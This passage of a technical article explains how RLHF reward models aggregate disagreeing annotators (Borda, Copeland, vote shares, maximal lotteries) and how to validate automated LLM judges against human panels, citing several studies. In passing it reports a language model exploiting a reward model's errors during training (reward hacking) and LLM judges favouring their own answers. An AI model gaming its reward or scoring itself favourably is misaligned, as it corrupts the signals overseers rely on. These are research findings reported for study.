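The right side is the output's Borda points per annotator. The left side is the model's predicted number of other outputs it beats. Training therefore makes each output's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, without necessarily matching them for each pair.

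To see why the order must follow the Borda count, we can add one half to both sides, as if each output also tied with itself. The sum on the left then covers the same scores for every output, and only *r*<sub>i</sub> differs. A higher *r*<sub>i</sub> makes every term larger, so the output with more Borda points must have the higher score.

In the earlier ten-output example, where three of five annotators rank A first and two rank it last, A's average win rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.93. A reward model trained on the separate judgments ranks B first and gives A the same score as E.

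A version with only A, B and C is small enough to solve by hand. With C's score set to 0, A's is 1.24 and B's is 1.55.

| | Annotators | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

The two percentages for A add up to 120% in both columns, as the equation requires, but the model ranks A and B in the opposite order from most annotators. No model that gives A, B and C one score each could reproduce the annotators' percentages. Annotators prefer A to B as often as they prefer A to C, so B and C would need the same score, but every annotator prefers B to C.

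The result is harmless if people disagree only because of random errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model orders outputs by their average value to people when the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, and that distribution meets mild conditions on its shape. Problems arise when some outputs divide people more than others, as A does. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count then favours broadly acceptable outputs over ones with narrower but stronger support, and critics object that this rewards blandness.

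The condition about equally likely pairs also matters. If some outputs come up more often, a more general version of the theorem replaces the plain average with the win rate against an output drawn at the same frequencies. In the example with three outputs, if A and B come up equally often, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Adding near-copies of C has much the same effect as drawing C more often, so the reward model is sensitive to clones, as the Borda count is. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight in the loss to outputs that resemble many others, but it still requires choosing how to measure the similarity of two texts.

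### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing each pair's judgments with the majority label makes training follow the Copeland rule. This is the Borda theorem applied to shares rounded to 0 or 100%. After rounding, an output's total is the number of majority votes it wins. In the ten-output example, A wins nine and B wins eight, so A comes first.

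When the majority labels form a consistent order, no finite scores minimize the training loss, because widening every gap between scores keeps lowering it. Adding a small penalty on large scores solves this, and the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues allows for one.

Neither method needs more data than the other, since the developer can compute majority labels from the separate judgments. Developers can't recover the separate judgments from majority labels, so when a project publishes only majority labels, everyone who later trains on them has to use majority vote. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects reduce votes to majority labels before training, treating the rest of the information as noise.

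### Does one label per pair explain RLHF's success?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well if standard training follows the Borda count, which can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. Their answer is that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. The share of labels favoring either output is then always 0 or 100%, and the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same ranking. They prove that training on such data puts an output first if it wins all its comparisons, and that if the labels form a consistent order, training recovers it.

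*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarizes the theorem as saying that RLHF satisfies these majority requirements when a single evaluator labels each comparison. The theorem is correct, but the "majority" in it is one person, and the summary is easy to misread as a statement about what most people want.

Suppose that in the ten-output example, 60% of the population ranks the outputs alphabetically and the other 40% uses the same order but puts A last. A different random member of the population judges each of the 45 pairs. A is the population's Condorcet winner, but it wins all nine of its comparisons only 1% of the time (0.6 to the ninth power). B, the Borda winner, comes first on its own 70% of the time and ties for first in nearly all the other cases. With one label per pair, the Borda winner therefore comes first far more often than the Condorcet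 winner.

If one person instead ranks all ten outputs, as InstructGPT's contractors did with shorter lists, the reward model learns that person's order. When that person is chosen at random, A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%, whereas a majority vote would always put A first.

Real reward models also learn from many prompts at once, which moves them further from the majority rule. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a study of classifiers, points out that training on labels drawn at random from annotators' votes has the same expected loss as training on the vote shares. The random labels only add noise, and add more where annotators disagree more. A reward model trained on thousands of similar comparisons, each with one label, will therefore tend to learn the vote shares, and so the Borda order.

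Another, simpler reason why breaking majority requirements may do little harm in practice is that many datasets have only two outputs per prompt, and with two outputs the rules always agree on the winner. Xiao and colleagues reject this explanation for the most advanced models, whose developers collected longer rankings. They also call RLHF's agreement with the majority requirements "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labels, and warn that it may disappear if developers collect several labels per pair. Even if the explanation for RLHF's success is wrong, their advice to choose the combining rule deliberately is sound.

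### What changes when one model scores every prompt

The discussion so far has assumed that each output can have any score. An actual reward model computes scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every prompt, so changing one output's score changes others too. With too few features, some orders are impossible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three outputs with feature values of 0, 1 and 2. A model that multiplies the feature by a constant can order them 0, 1, 2 or 2, 1, 0, but can't produce the other four orders.

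Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study what this does to two basic requirements, or axioms.

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one output to another, it must get the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majorities form a consistent order that the model can represent, the scores must follow that order.

When outputs can have any score, the Borda count meets the first requirement but not the second, and the Copeland rule meets both. Ge and colleagues prove that linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, can fail both requirements when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any similar loss, even when each annotator's preferences fit a weighted sum.

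Reward-model training can fail the first requirement even though everyone agrees on the pair. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains this failure with a single annotator and a limit on the size of the weights. In a numerical version, the features are detail and accuracy, and the annotator cares five times as much about accuracy as about detail.

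| Output | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the annotator | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator prefers X to Y and Y to Z. In two of the three comparisons, the outputs differ greatly in detail, so the model gets the lowest total penalty by putting nearly all its weight on detail. It then predicts those two comparisons correctly with high confidence and gets the third wrong. The annotator's own weights would order all three outputs correctly, but the gaps between X and the others would be so small that the total penalty would be higher.

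Disagreement among annotators can limit the model's weights without any explicit rule, because when people split on a pair, a wide gap between its scores in either direction raises the penalty on somebody's judgment. The model then fits common or large differences at the expense of rare or small ones, even if everyone agrees about the small ones.

Majority labels don't fully solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that a linear model trained on them can achieve majority consistency, but prove that no linear rule using only majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. This limit doesn't apply to Xiao and colleagues' proof, which allows every output its own score. Ge and colleagues propose a different procedure that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, taking outputs in Copeland order where a linear model and the unanimous preferences allow it.

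More flexible models don't necessarily prevent these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both can still occur when scores are polynomials of the features, for any fixed limit on the degree, and that the Pareto failure can still occur with small neural networks of a fixed size. With better data, a linear model can respect unanimous preferences. This holds, under some further assumptions, when comparisons cover every direction of difference between outputs equally and all the differences are the same size, but the model can still overrule majorities.

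These are worst cases, built from carefully placed outputs, and the proofs don't show how often real reward models fail. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, which the linear model leaves out, and large panels are rarely unanimous. Nasipuri and colleagues tested a method that lets each output's score depart slightly from the linear formula but penalizes the departures. It then uses only the linear part, since only that can score new outputs. On a human-preference dataset with individual annotators' labels, the method violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model, so some of the failures are avoidable, at least in linear models.

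### Training on vote shares

A developer who has several labels per pair can use the share of votes as the training target. For a pair on which a share *p* of annotators prefers A, the penalty is

$$-p \ln \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The penalty for a pair labeled with its vote share is the average penalty over the separate judgments, so training on vote shares also leads to the Borda count. The only difference from training on the separate judgments is that a pair with five judgments counts the same as a pair with three.

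*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this kind of target in classification. When people persistently disagree, the distribution of their answers estimates the true probabilities better than any single answer does, and a model that outputs probabilities should learn from that distribution.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label by training reward models from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and testing them on RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what people chose, so lower is better.

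| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Models trained on vote shares did better on both measures in three of the four comparisons, but those trained on majority labels did better in the fourth, by more than four points of accuracy. The difference was clearest in the Brier scores on PPE-P, where models trained on majority labels were overconfident. Fang and colleagues confirm that training on vote shares produces smaller gaps between scores.

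The developers also used the MultiPref reward models to select outputs from a 1-billion-parameter language model and to train it. A stronger reward model then judged the results. Reward models based on majority labels and on vote shares did about equally well at picking the best of several outputs. However, training the language model against the majority-label reward model soon led to worse outputs, because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. This favours vote shares for RLHF, but it is one experiment with small models, and people did not judge the outputs.

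MultiPref and HelpSteer3 have only two outputs per prompt, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule always give the same ranking, and these results can't show which rule is better. The differences come from how strongly each pair influences training. A proper test of the two rules would need several rankings of many outputs per prompt.

Training on vote shares also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell where people disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained classifiers to detect sexism in Arabic comments and found that using vote shares changed which comments the models matched annotators on more than it changed how closely they matched overall. The models' predictions moved towards the middle of the scale, which helps on disputed comments and hurts on clear ones. The models identified disputed comments only slightly better than a simple word-counting baseline. A reward model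 has the same difficulty, because a small gap between two scores may mean that everyone finds the outputs about equally good or that people have strong and opposite preferences.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to distinguish these cases, which they call distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each output instead of one. In the simpler version it gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the probability that A wins is

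$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

This model can fit the annotators' percentages for A, B and C if A has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C have means of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. It then predicts a 59% chance that A is preferred to B, a 61% chance that A is preferred to C, and a nearly 100% chance that B is preferred to C. A's large standard deviation indicates that A is the output people disagree about.

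A developer can then choose how to treat divisive outputs. Ranking by the mean puts A first, while ranking by a low percentile, which reflects the views of the people who like an output least, puts B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method using a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data didn't show which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers then used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm) to check how often the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

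| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The models that predicted a distribution did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers used the mean. They did better when the researchers used the low percentile, which penalizes answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. The disagreement was partly artificial, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction so that the reward model couldn't infer the instruction from the prompt. Disagreement between two sets of instructions may also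 be easier to detect than differences in taste.

Fang and colleagues found that reward models that predict a mean and a standard deviation for each output did about as well as ordinary ones on their four datasets. One reason is that comparisons alone don't fix the scale, since doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues added two rough labels for each output, showing whether its quality was above a low threshold and whether it was above a high one. On MultiPref, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the extra labels came from other reward models and language models, so some of the gain may come from those models' quality ratings rather than from better use of the annotators' disagreement.

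Another option is to train several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* fits a small set that together reproduces the vote shares. In the ten-output example, two models would reproduce every percentage exactly if one ranked the outputs alphabetically and had a weight of 60%, and the other put A last and had a weight of 40%. The developer would still have to decide which model to use when the chatbot answers.

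### Answering a cycle with a mixture of outputs

In a Condorcet cycle, whichever output is chosen as the winner, a majority prefers another output. A maximal lottery avoids this by assigning probabilities to the outputs instead of choosing one winner. No other lottery beats it on average when one output is drawn from each and the population votes between the two. Halpern and colleagues note that a maximal lottery is the same as optimal play in a two-player game in which each player picks an output and the payoff is the margin of the vote.

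In the earlier cycle with nine annotators, A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. In a cycle of three, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery picks A with probability 5/9, B with 1/9 and C with 3/9. Against a fixed choice of A, for example, the mixture's average margin is

$$\frac{1}{9}(-3) + \frac{3}{9}(1) = 0$$

The same holds against B and C. The lottery's result differs noticeably from those of the other rules. Average rank puts C last, but the lottery picks C three times as often as B because C is the only output that beats A.

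Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model that takes two outputs and predicts which one people would prefer. It doesn't score outputs individually, so a cycle causes no contradiction. They then train the language model against versions of itself, rewarding it for outputs that beat the other version's. This process ends at the maximal lottery in the ideal case, with a single prompt and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

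If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the ten-output example it would pick A every time, so the 40% who rank A last would always get their last choice. The same would happen if the majority were only 51%. The lottery therefore represents disagreement only when majorities conflict. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead that the model's behaviour reflect how many people hold each preference.

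Halpern and colleagues also report a theoretical argument for Nash learning. It assumes that each person values outputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, where a higher η means people more reliably pick the output they value more. Each method is scored by the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value it achieves, so lower is better. For large η, this ratio is at least about η for a model that always writes the Borda winner, and at most about η/2 for the maximal lottery. No method that uses only such comparisons can do better than η/2. This guarantee covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that Nash learning gives better answers to ordinary prompts.

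### When a minority has more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which replies they find more helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, US federal aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer replies without this information. RLHF then trains the chatbot to leave it out, which slightly improves replies for most students but seriously harms those who need the grant to afford college.

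Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes, and that including the information about the grant lowers the reply's value by 1 point for each of them, because of the extra reading, but raises it by 20 points for each of the others. Including it raises the average by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But the comparisons show only an 80 to 20 vote against it, so the reply without it wins under both the Borda count and the Copeland rule. Adding a compromise reply that mentions the grant in one line doesn't change the winner under either rule if 80% rank the replies from least to most information about the grant and 20% rank them the other way.

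Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't contain enough information for a method to maximize average value instead of counting votes. Suppose output A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split 50 to 50 between A and B, so any method trained on the comparisons must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. Methods that predict a distribution of scores have the same limitation.

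Projects can instead collect information about how strongly annotators hold their preferences. A reward model fitted to numerical ratings by ordinary least squares learns the average value only if annotators use the scale in the same way, and they often don't. Halpern and colleagues mention other options, such as recording how long people take to choose or asking each person for two comparisons instead of one. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one divided between strong opposing preferences.

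Giving strong preferences more weight caters to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. It also gives people who know that strength counts a reason to exaggerate. Majority rule, meanwhile, does not always lose value. In another of their examples, A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has both the highest average value and a majority over each of the others, but the Borda count puts B first.

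For the Pell Grant, a better solution is to tailor the reply to the student. The students disagree because their circumstances differ, but the reward model's input includes only the question and the reply. If the chatbot asks about family income, or the prompt includes it, the developer can train on low-income students' preferences for low-income students, and most of the conflict disappears. A random mixture that mentions the grant in 20% of replies would still leave it out for 80% of the students who need it. However, according to Halpern and colleagues, personalized replies risk narrowing the information people see and reinforcing the views they already hold.

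## Checking an automated judge's ranking against a panel of people

Many projects now use a small panel of people mainly to check a language model that does most of the ranking. This automated judge might rank the outputs for 100,000 prompts, while the panel ranks the outputs for 100 of them. If the two sets of rankings for those 100 prompts are close enough, the project accepts the judge's rankings for the rest.

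The check has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the prompts that the judge will handle.
2. Have *m* people rank each prompt's outputs separately, without seeing the judge's ranking.
3. Combine their rankings.
4. Have the judge rank the same outputs, and calculate the correlation between its ranking and the panel's combined ranking for each prompt.
5. Compare each person with the combined ranking of the rest of the panel, and compare the judge with those same rankings.

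If a developer adjusts the judge's instructions until its rankings match the panel's, they need a new sample for the final check. Measuring how well people agree with each other is easy to leave out, but a correlation of 0.7 between judge and panel could be excellent or poor depending on that agreement.

### Why a noisy panel caps the score

Suppose a judge ranks outputs exactly as an infinitely large panel would. Its correlation with a panel of three will still be below 1, because the three people's average ranks partly reflect who happened to be on the panel.

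The size of the shortfall follows from the panel's reliability, *R*. If the correlation between one panel's average ranks and those of the whole pool is *k*, the correlation between two independent panels is *k* × *k*, because both contain noise. So *k*² = *R*. The perfect judge has no noise, so only one factor of *k* applies:

$$\text{highest expected correlation} = \sqrt{R}$$

If three annotators' rankings have a mean correlation of 0.4, the panel's reliability *R* is 0.67, so the cap is about 0.82. The table gives the cap for other panels, using the Spearman–Brown formula for *R*.

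| Annotators | *r* = 0.64 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Dividing a judge's correlation by the cap estimates what the correlation would be with an infinitely large panel. A judge that scores 0.70 against the panel of three would score 0.70/0.82, or about 0.86. Any error in the estimate of *R* carries over to this result, which can exceed 1 when there are few prompts.

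The cap is higher than the score a second panel would get. A second panel of three people would correlate with the first at only 0.67, so a judge that scores 0.70 does better than three new people would, but is still well short of perfect.

The cap helps interpret the results of *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, in which four experts in data analysis ranked short reports, each a chart with a written interpretation. Kendall's *W* for the experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, which corresponds to mean Spearman correlations between 0.35 and 0.53. On the two datasets used to test automated judges, the experts' correlations with each other were about 0.45 and 0.52, so even a perfect judge would be expected to reach mean correlations of only about 0.67 and 0.72 with the individual experts. The strictest of the three judges came close, with 0.60 and 0.72.

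The task was easier than ordinary ranking, though, because the experts ranked only five reports for each judge and dataset, spread evenly from the judge's lowest score to its highest. Each judge had its own five reports, so some of the difference between judges may come from the reports. Rankings this short can also agree by chance, since two random rankings of five reports have a Kendall's tau of 0.6 or more 12% of the time.

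### Comparing the judge and people on equal terms

An easy mistake is to compare the judge with the panel's majority but people only with one another, which makes the judge look better than a person even when the two are equally accurate. Suppose the judge and each person are right on 84% of pairs. Two people will then agree with each other on 73% of pairs, but the judge will agree with the majority of three people on 79% and with the majority of five on 82%, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person does.

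The opposite mistake is to compare each person with a majority that includes their own vote. In a panel of three, each person would then match the majority 86.5% of the time, while the judge would match it only 79% of the time. Even if all three people chose at random, each would match the majority 75% of the time.

Leave-one-out comparison avoids both mistakes. It removes each person from the panel in turn, combines the others' rankings, compares both the judge's ranking and the removed person's with the combined one, and averages the results over the panel. With five annotators and a mean correlation of 0.4 between pairs, a typical person's ranking has a correlation of 0.54 with the average of the other four, and a perfect judge's has a correlation of 0.85. A judge's correlation is much easier to interpret next to these two figures.

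Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, used this method for a test of how well models follow instructions. They took 438 instructions in 11 categories and compared outputs from four models with those of a fixed baseline model, which gave 1,752 pairs. Four people judged each pair. For every set of three people, the researchers took the most common verdict and checked whether the fourth person, or the judge, agreed with it.

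People matched the other three annotators 67.0% of the time. The best single judge, Llama-3.1-70B with a human-written reference answer in its instructions, matched the annotators 67.9% of the time. Using a different method for each category raised this to 69.4%, but the researchers chose the methods by their scores on these same pairs, which favours the combination.

The judge was about as good as one person, but it is hard to know how much better a judge could be. If every pair were equally hard, people would be right about 75% of the time and the majority of three would be right 84% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with that majority on 84% of pairs. If people all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect judge would agree with the majority on only 67%. A project with four annotators can check which case is closer to its own data by counting unanimous pairs.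 All four would agree on about 32% of pairs in the first case and about 42% in the second.

Overall figures can also hide where a judge goes wrong. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a dataset with five people's labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and the majority label from 20 runs of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model seemed to do as well as a person.

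| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between majority and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge looked better than people only on the disputed items. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that it seems close to the majority largely because the labels are noisy, and they recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. The comparison in the top row is also unfair, but to the judge, because alpha is 1.00 only because the researchers selected items on which everyone agreed. A sixth person wouldn't have matched every time. Still, five people seldom all make the same mistake, so the 11% of unanimous items that the judge labeled differently are the best places to look for its errors.

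### The alternative annotator test

Leave-one-out figures don't show how closely a judge must agree with the panel to be good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a yes-or-no test of whether the judge can replace a human annotator.

1. Remove one annotator from the panel.
2. For each item, calculate how closely the judge's answer matches the remaining annotators' answers, and do the same for the removed annotator's answer. For labels, this is the share of the others who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is based on the squared differences.
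3. Find the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the removed annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a one-sided *t*-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the judge wins against that annotator.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
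6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators. With two, removing one leaves a single person, so the test only shows which of the two the judge resembles more. The *t*-test needs at least 30 items. In their experiments, 50 to 100 were usually enough, although an allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

The allowance is there because human work costs more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice has a large effect on the result. Suppose that, of 100 items, the expert matches the others better on 25, the judge does on 20, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the expert's share is 80% and the judge's is 75%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins the test although it did worse than the expert. With an allowance of 0.1,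 it doesn't win. In the experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough given the chosen allowance, so a project should report the allowance it used.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some set of instructions. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two models' conversations. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator on 77% of those items but still failed. That failure is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because each item had only about two annotators, so removing one usually left just one person to compare with.

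Calderon and colleagues apply the test to ranks by replacing each score with the item's place in that annotator's list. If people rank ten outputs for each prompt, the ten places aren't independent, so it is safer to treat the whole ranking for a prompt as one item and measure agreement with Kendall's tau.

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge gives the majority's label if the test counts exact matches, and the average score if it uses squared differences. A judge developed for one target can therefore lose on the other. The test also takes the panel as its standard, which makes it easier to pass when annotators are careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report the agreement among annotators alongside the result.

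### When the judge's scores are close

A judge that gives scores can be reliable for some comparisons and useless for others. The clearest data come from *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100, and people compared the slides in pairs without knowing which agent had made each one. They preferred one slide in 2,990 of their 4,270 judgments.

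| Gap between the judge's two scores | Human judgments | Agreement, one run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

In a single run, the judge agreed with people 72.4% of the time overall, but only about 54% of the time when the gap was below 5 points, as it was in 31% of comparisons. A project could accept the judge's choice when the gap is at least 10 points, which covers 42% of these comparisons, and send the rest to people.

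Fan and colleagues treat gaps under 2 points as ties between slides of equal quality. They may be right, but the judge could also be missing a difference that people notice. Settling this would require several people to compare the same close pairs, since they would agree with each other only if there were a real difference. ReFigBench had more than one annotator on only 154 pairs in total.

On those 154 pairs, people agreed 59.1% of the time, which Fan and colleagues contrast with the judge's 72.4%. With so few pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The two figures also may not be comparable, because the 72.4% leaves out ties, which made up 30% of the human judgments. If the 59.1% includes ties, it should be compared with the judge's agreement when "tie" is a possible answer, which was only 51 to 53%.

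The judge did far better at ranking agents than at ranking individual slides. Across the ten agents, each a combination of model and software, its average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with a ranking computed from the human choices. Each average covers 1,000 slides, so many individual errors cancel out. A high correlation between rankings of agents therefore doesn't show that a judge can rank ten outputs for one prompt.

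### Several runs or several judges as a panel

An automated judge can also rank the same outputs differently from one run to the next. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) had GPT-4 rank seven outputs for each of 2,714 prompts five times, changing only the order in which the outputs appeared and the order in which GPT-4 had to discuss them. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked outputs came first all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom-ranked ones came last all five times.

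Devine treated the five GPT-4 runs as a panel, using the Borda count to choose the best and worst output for each prompt and Kendall's *W* to measure how consistent the runs were. A language model trained on the most consistent half of the prompts beat one trained on all of them in five of six languages. This method, Repeat Ranking, is a cheap way to remove prompts where the order of presentation decides the result, but *W* here measures only the agreement among GPT-4's own rankings.

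Judges that compare two outputs at a time can produce cycles. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten outputs per prompt and found at least one cycle for 64% of programming prompts and 38% of mathematics prompts. Their method adds up the preferences of several judges, then tries to eliminate all cycles by removing preferences with the smallest possible total weight. This is essentially the Kemeny rule, although they use a fast approximation that isn't necessary for ten outputs.

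In an evaluation of the method, three small models chose the best of ten answers. The method's average score on five tests was 57.0, compared with 54.9 without removing cycles and 53.7 with majority voting. Most of those tests have correct answers, so the result shows that the method is better at selecting correct answers, not that it agrees more closely with people's tastes.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* had six models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings using several rules. The Kemeny rule came closest to human rankings by mean Pearson correlation, at 0.37, compared with 0.34 for Copeland's rule, 0.30 for the Borda count and 0.31 for the best single model. By mean Kendall's tau, Dodgson's rule, which favours the output that needs the fewest swaps to become a Condorcet winner, was slightly ahead of Kemeny, at 0.370 against 0.362. These differences are weak grounds for choosing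 a rule because the correlations varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The human reference, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, is also a poor match for the task because it ranks the six models in the same order for every question. If a usually weak model wrote the best answer to a question, a judge that ranked it first would score lower.

Averaging can also help within a single run. A judge that scores outputs from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each number, and the final score can be either the most probable number or the mean weighted by probability. This is like running the judge many times and taking either the most common score or the mean. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the mean more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

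The most probable score does worse than the mean partly because it produces many ties. When GPT-4o scored outputs one at a time without written reasoning, its most probable scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right output in 72% of those. Using the mean raised overall accuracy from 84% to 88%. The accuracy figures for MT-Bench cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which people were unanimous, but the mean also came closer to people's vote shares on the full set.

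### Why repeated runs cannot replace people

Averaging repeated runs of the judge reduces only the errors that change from run to run. It doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share, such as a preference for long answers, just as adding people to a panel doesn't remove a bias they all share. In *ReFigBench*, averaging three runs raised the judge's agreement with people only from 72.4% to 75.1%.

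Running the same judge repeatedly can add little independent information. In *Beyond correlation*, Claude 3 Sonnet's 20 runs agreed with an alpha of 0.96 overall and 0.93 on the most disputed items, where alpha among people was 0.04. GPT-4's rankings in Devine's study were far less stable, probably in part because the outputs appeared in a different order each time. Rerunning a judge without shuffling the outputs can therefore make it look more dependable than it is. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, if the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.8, five runs are worth about 1.2 independent judges, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.25.

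Some of a model's inconsistency won't average out over repeated runs either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare every pair of 50 items many times, on tasks such as choosing the funnier joke. If a model's choices came from one ranking plus random noise, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this pattern far more often than noise would explain, even when the wording and order of presentation stayed the same. More runs would measure these violations more precisely but wouldn't remove them. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking did, but those rankings all come from a single model's training, so they aren't a sample of the public's views.

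Using different models helps more, because some of their errors differ. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, models tended to rank their own answers higher than the other models did, and combining all six rankings removed most of the effect. But combining models doesn't remove the errors they share. A second judge for *ReFigBench*, from another company, ranked the ten systems almost exactly as GPT-5.4 had, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Both used the same scoring instructions, which gave a quarter of the points to how easy a slide is to edit. People seemed to care more about how the slides looked, and adding a third model with the same instructions wouldn't have revealed this.

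Language models shouldn't replace missing people on the panel that checks the judge. If two of five "annotators" are language models, leave-one-out comparison raises the judge's score when it shares the models' errors, and makes the human annotators look like outliers.
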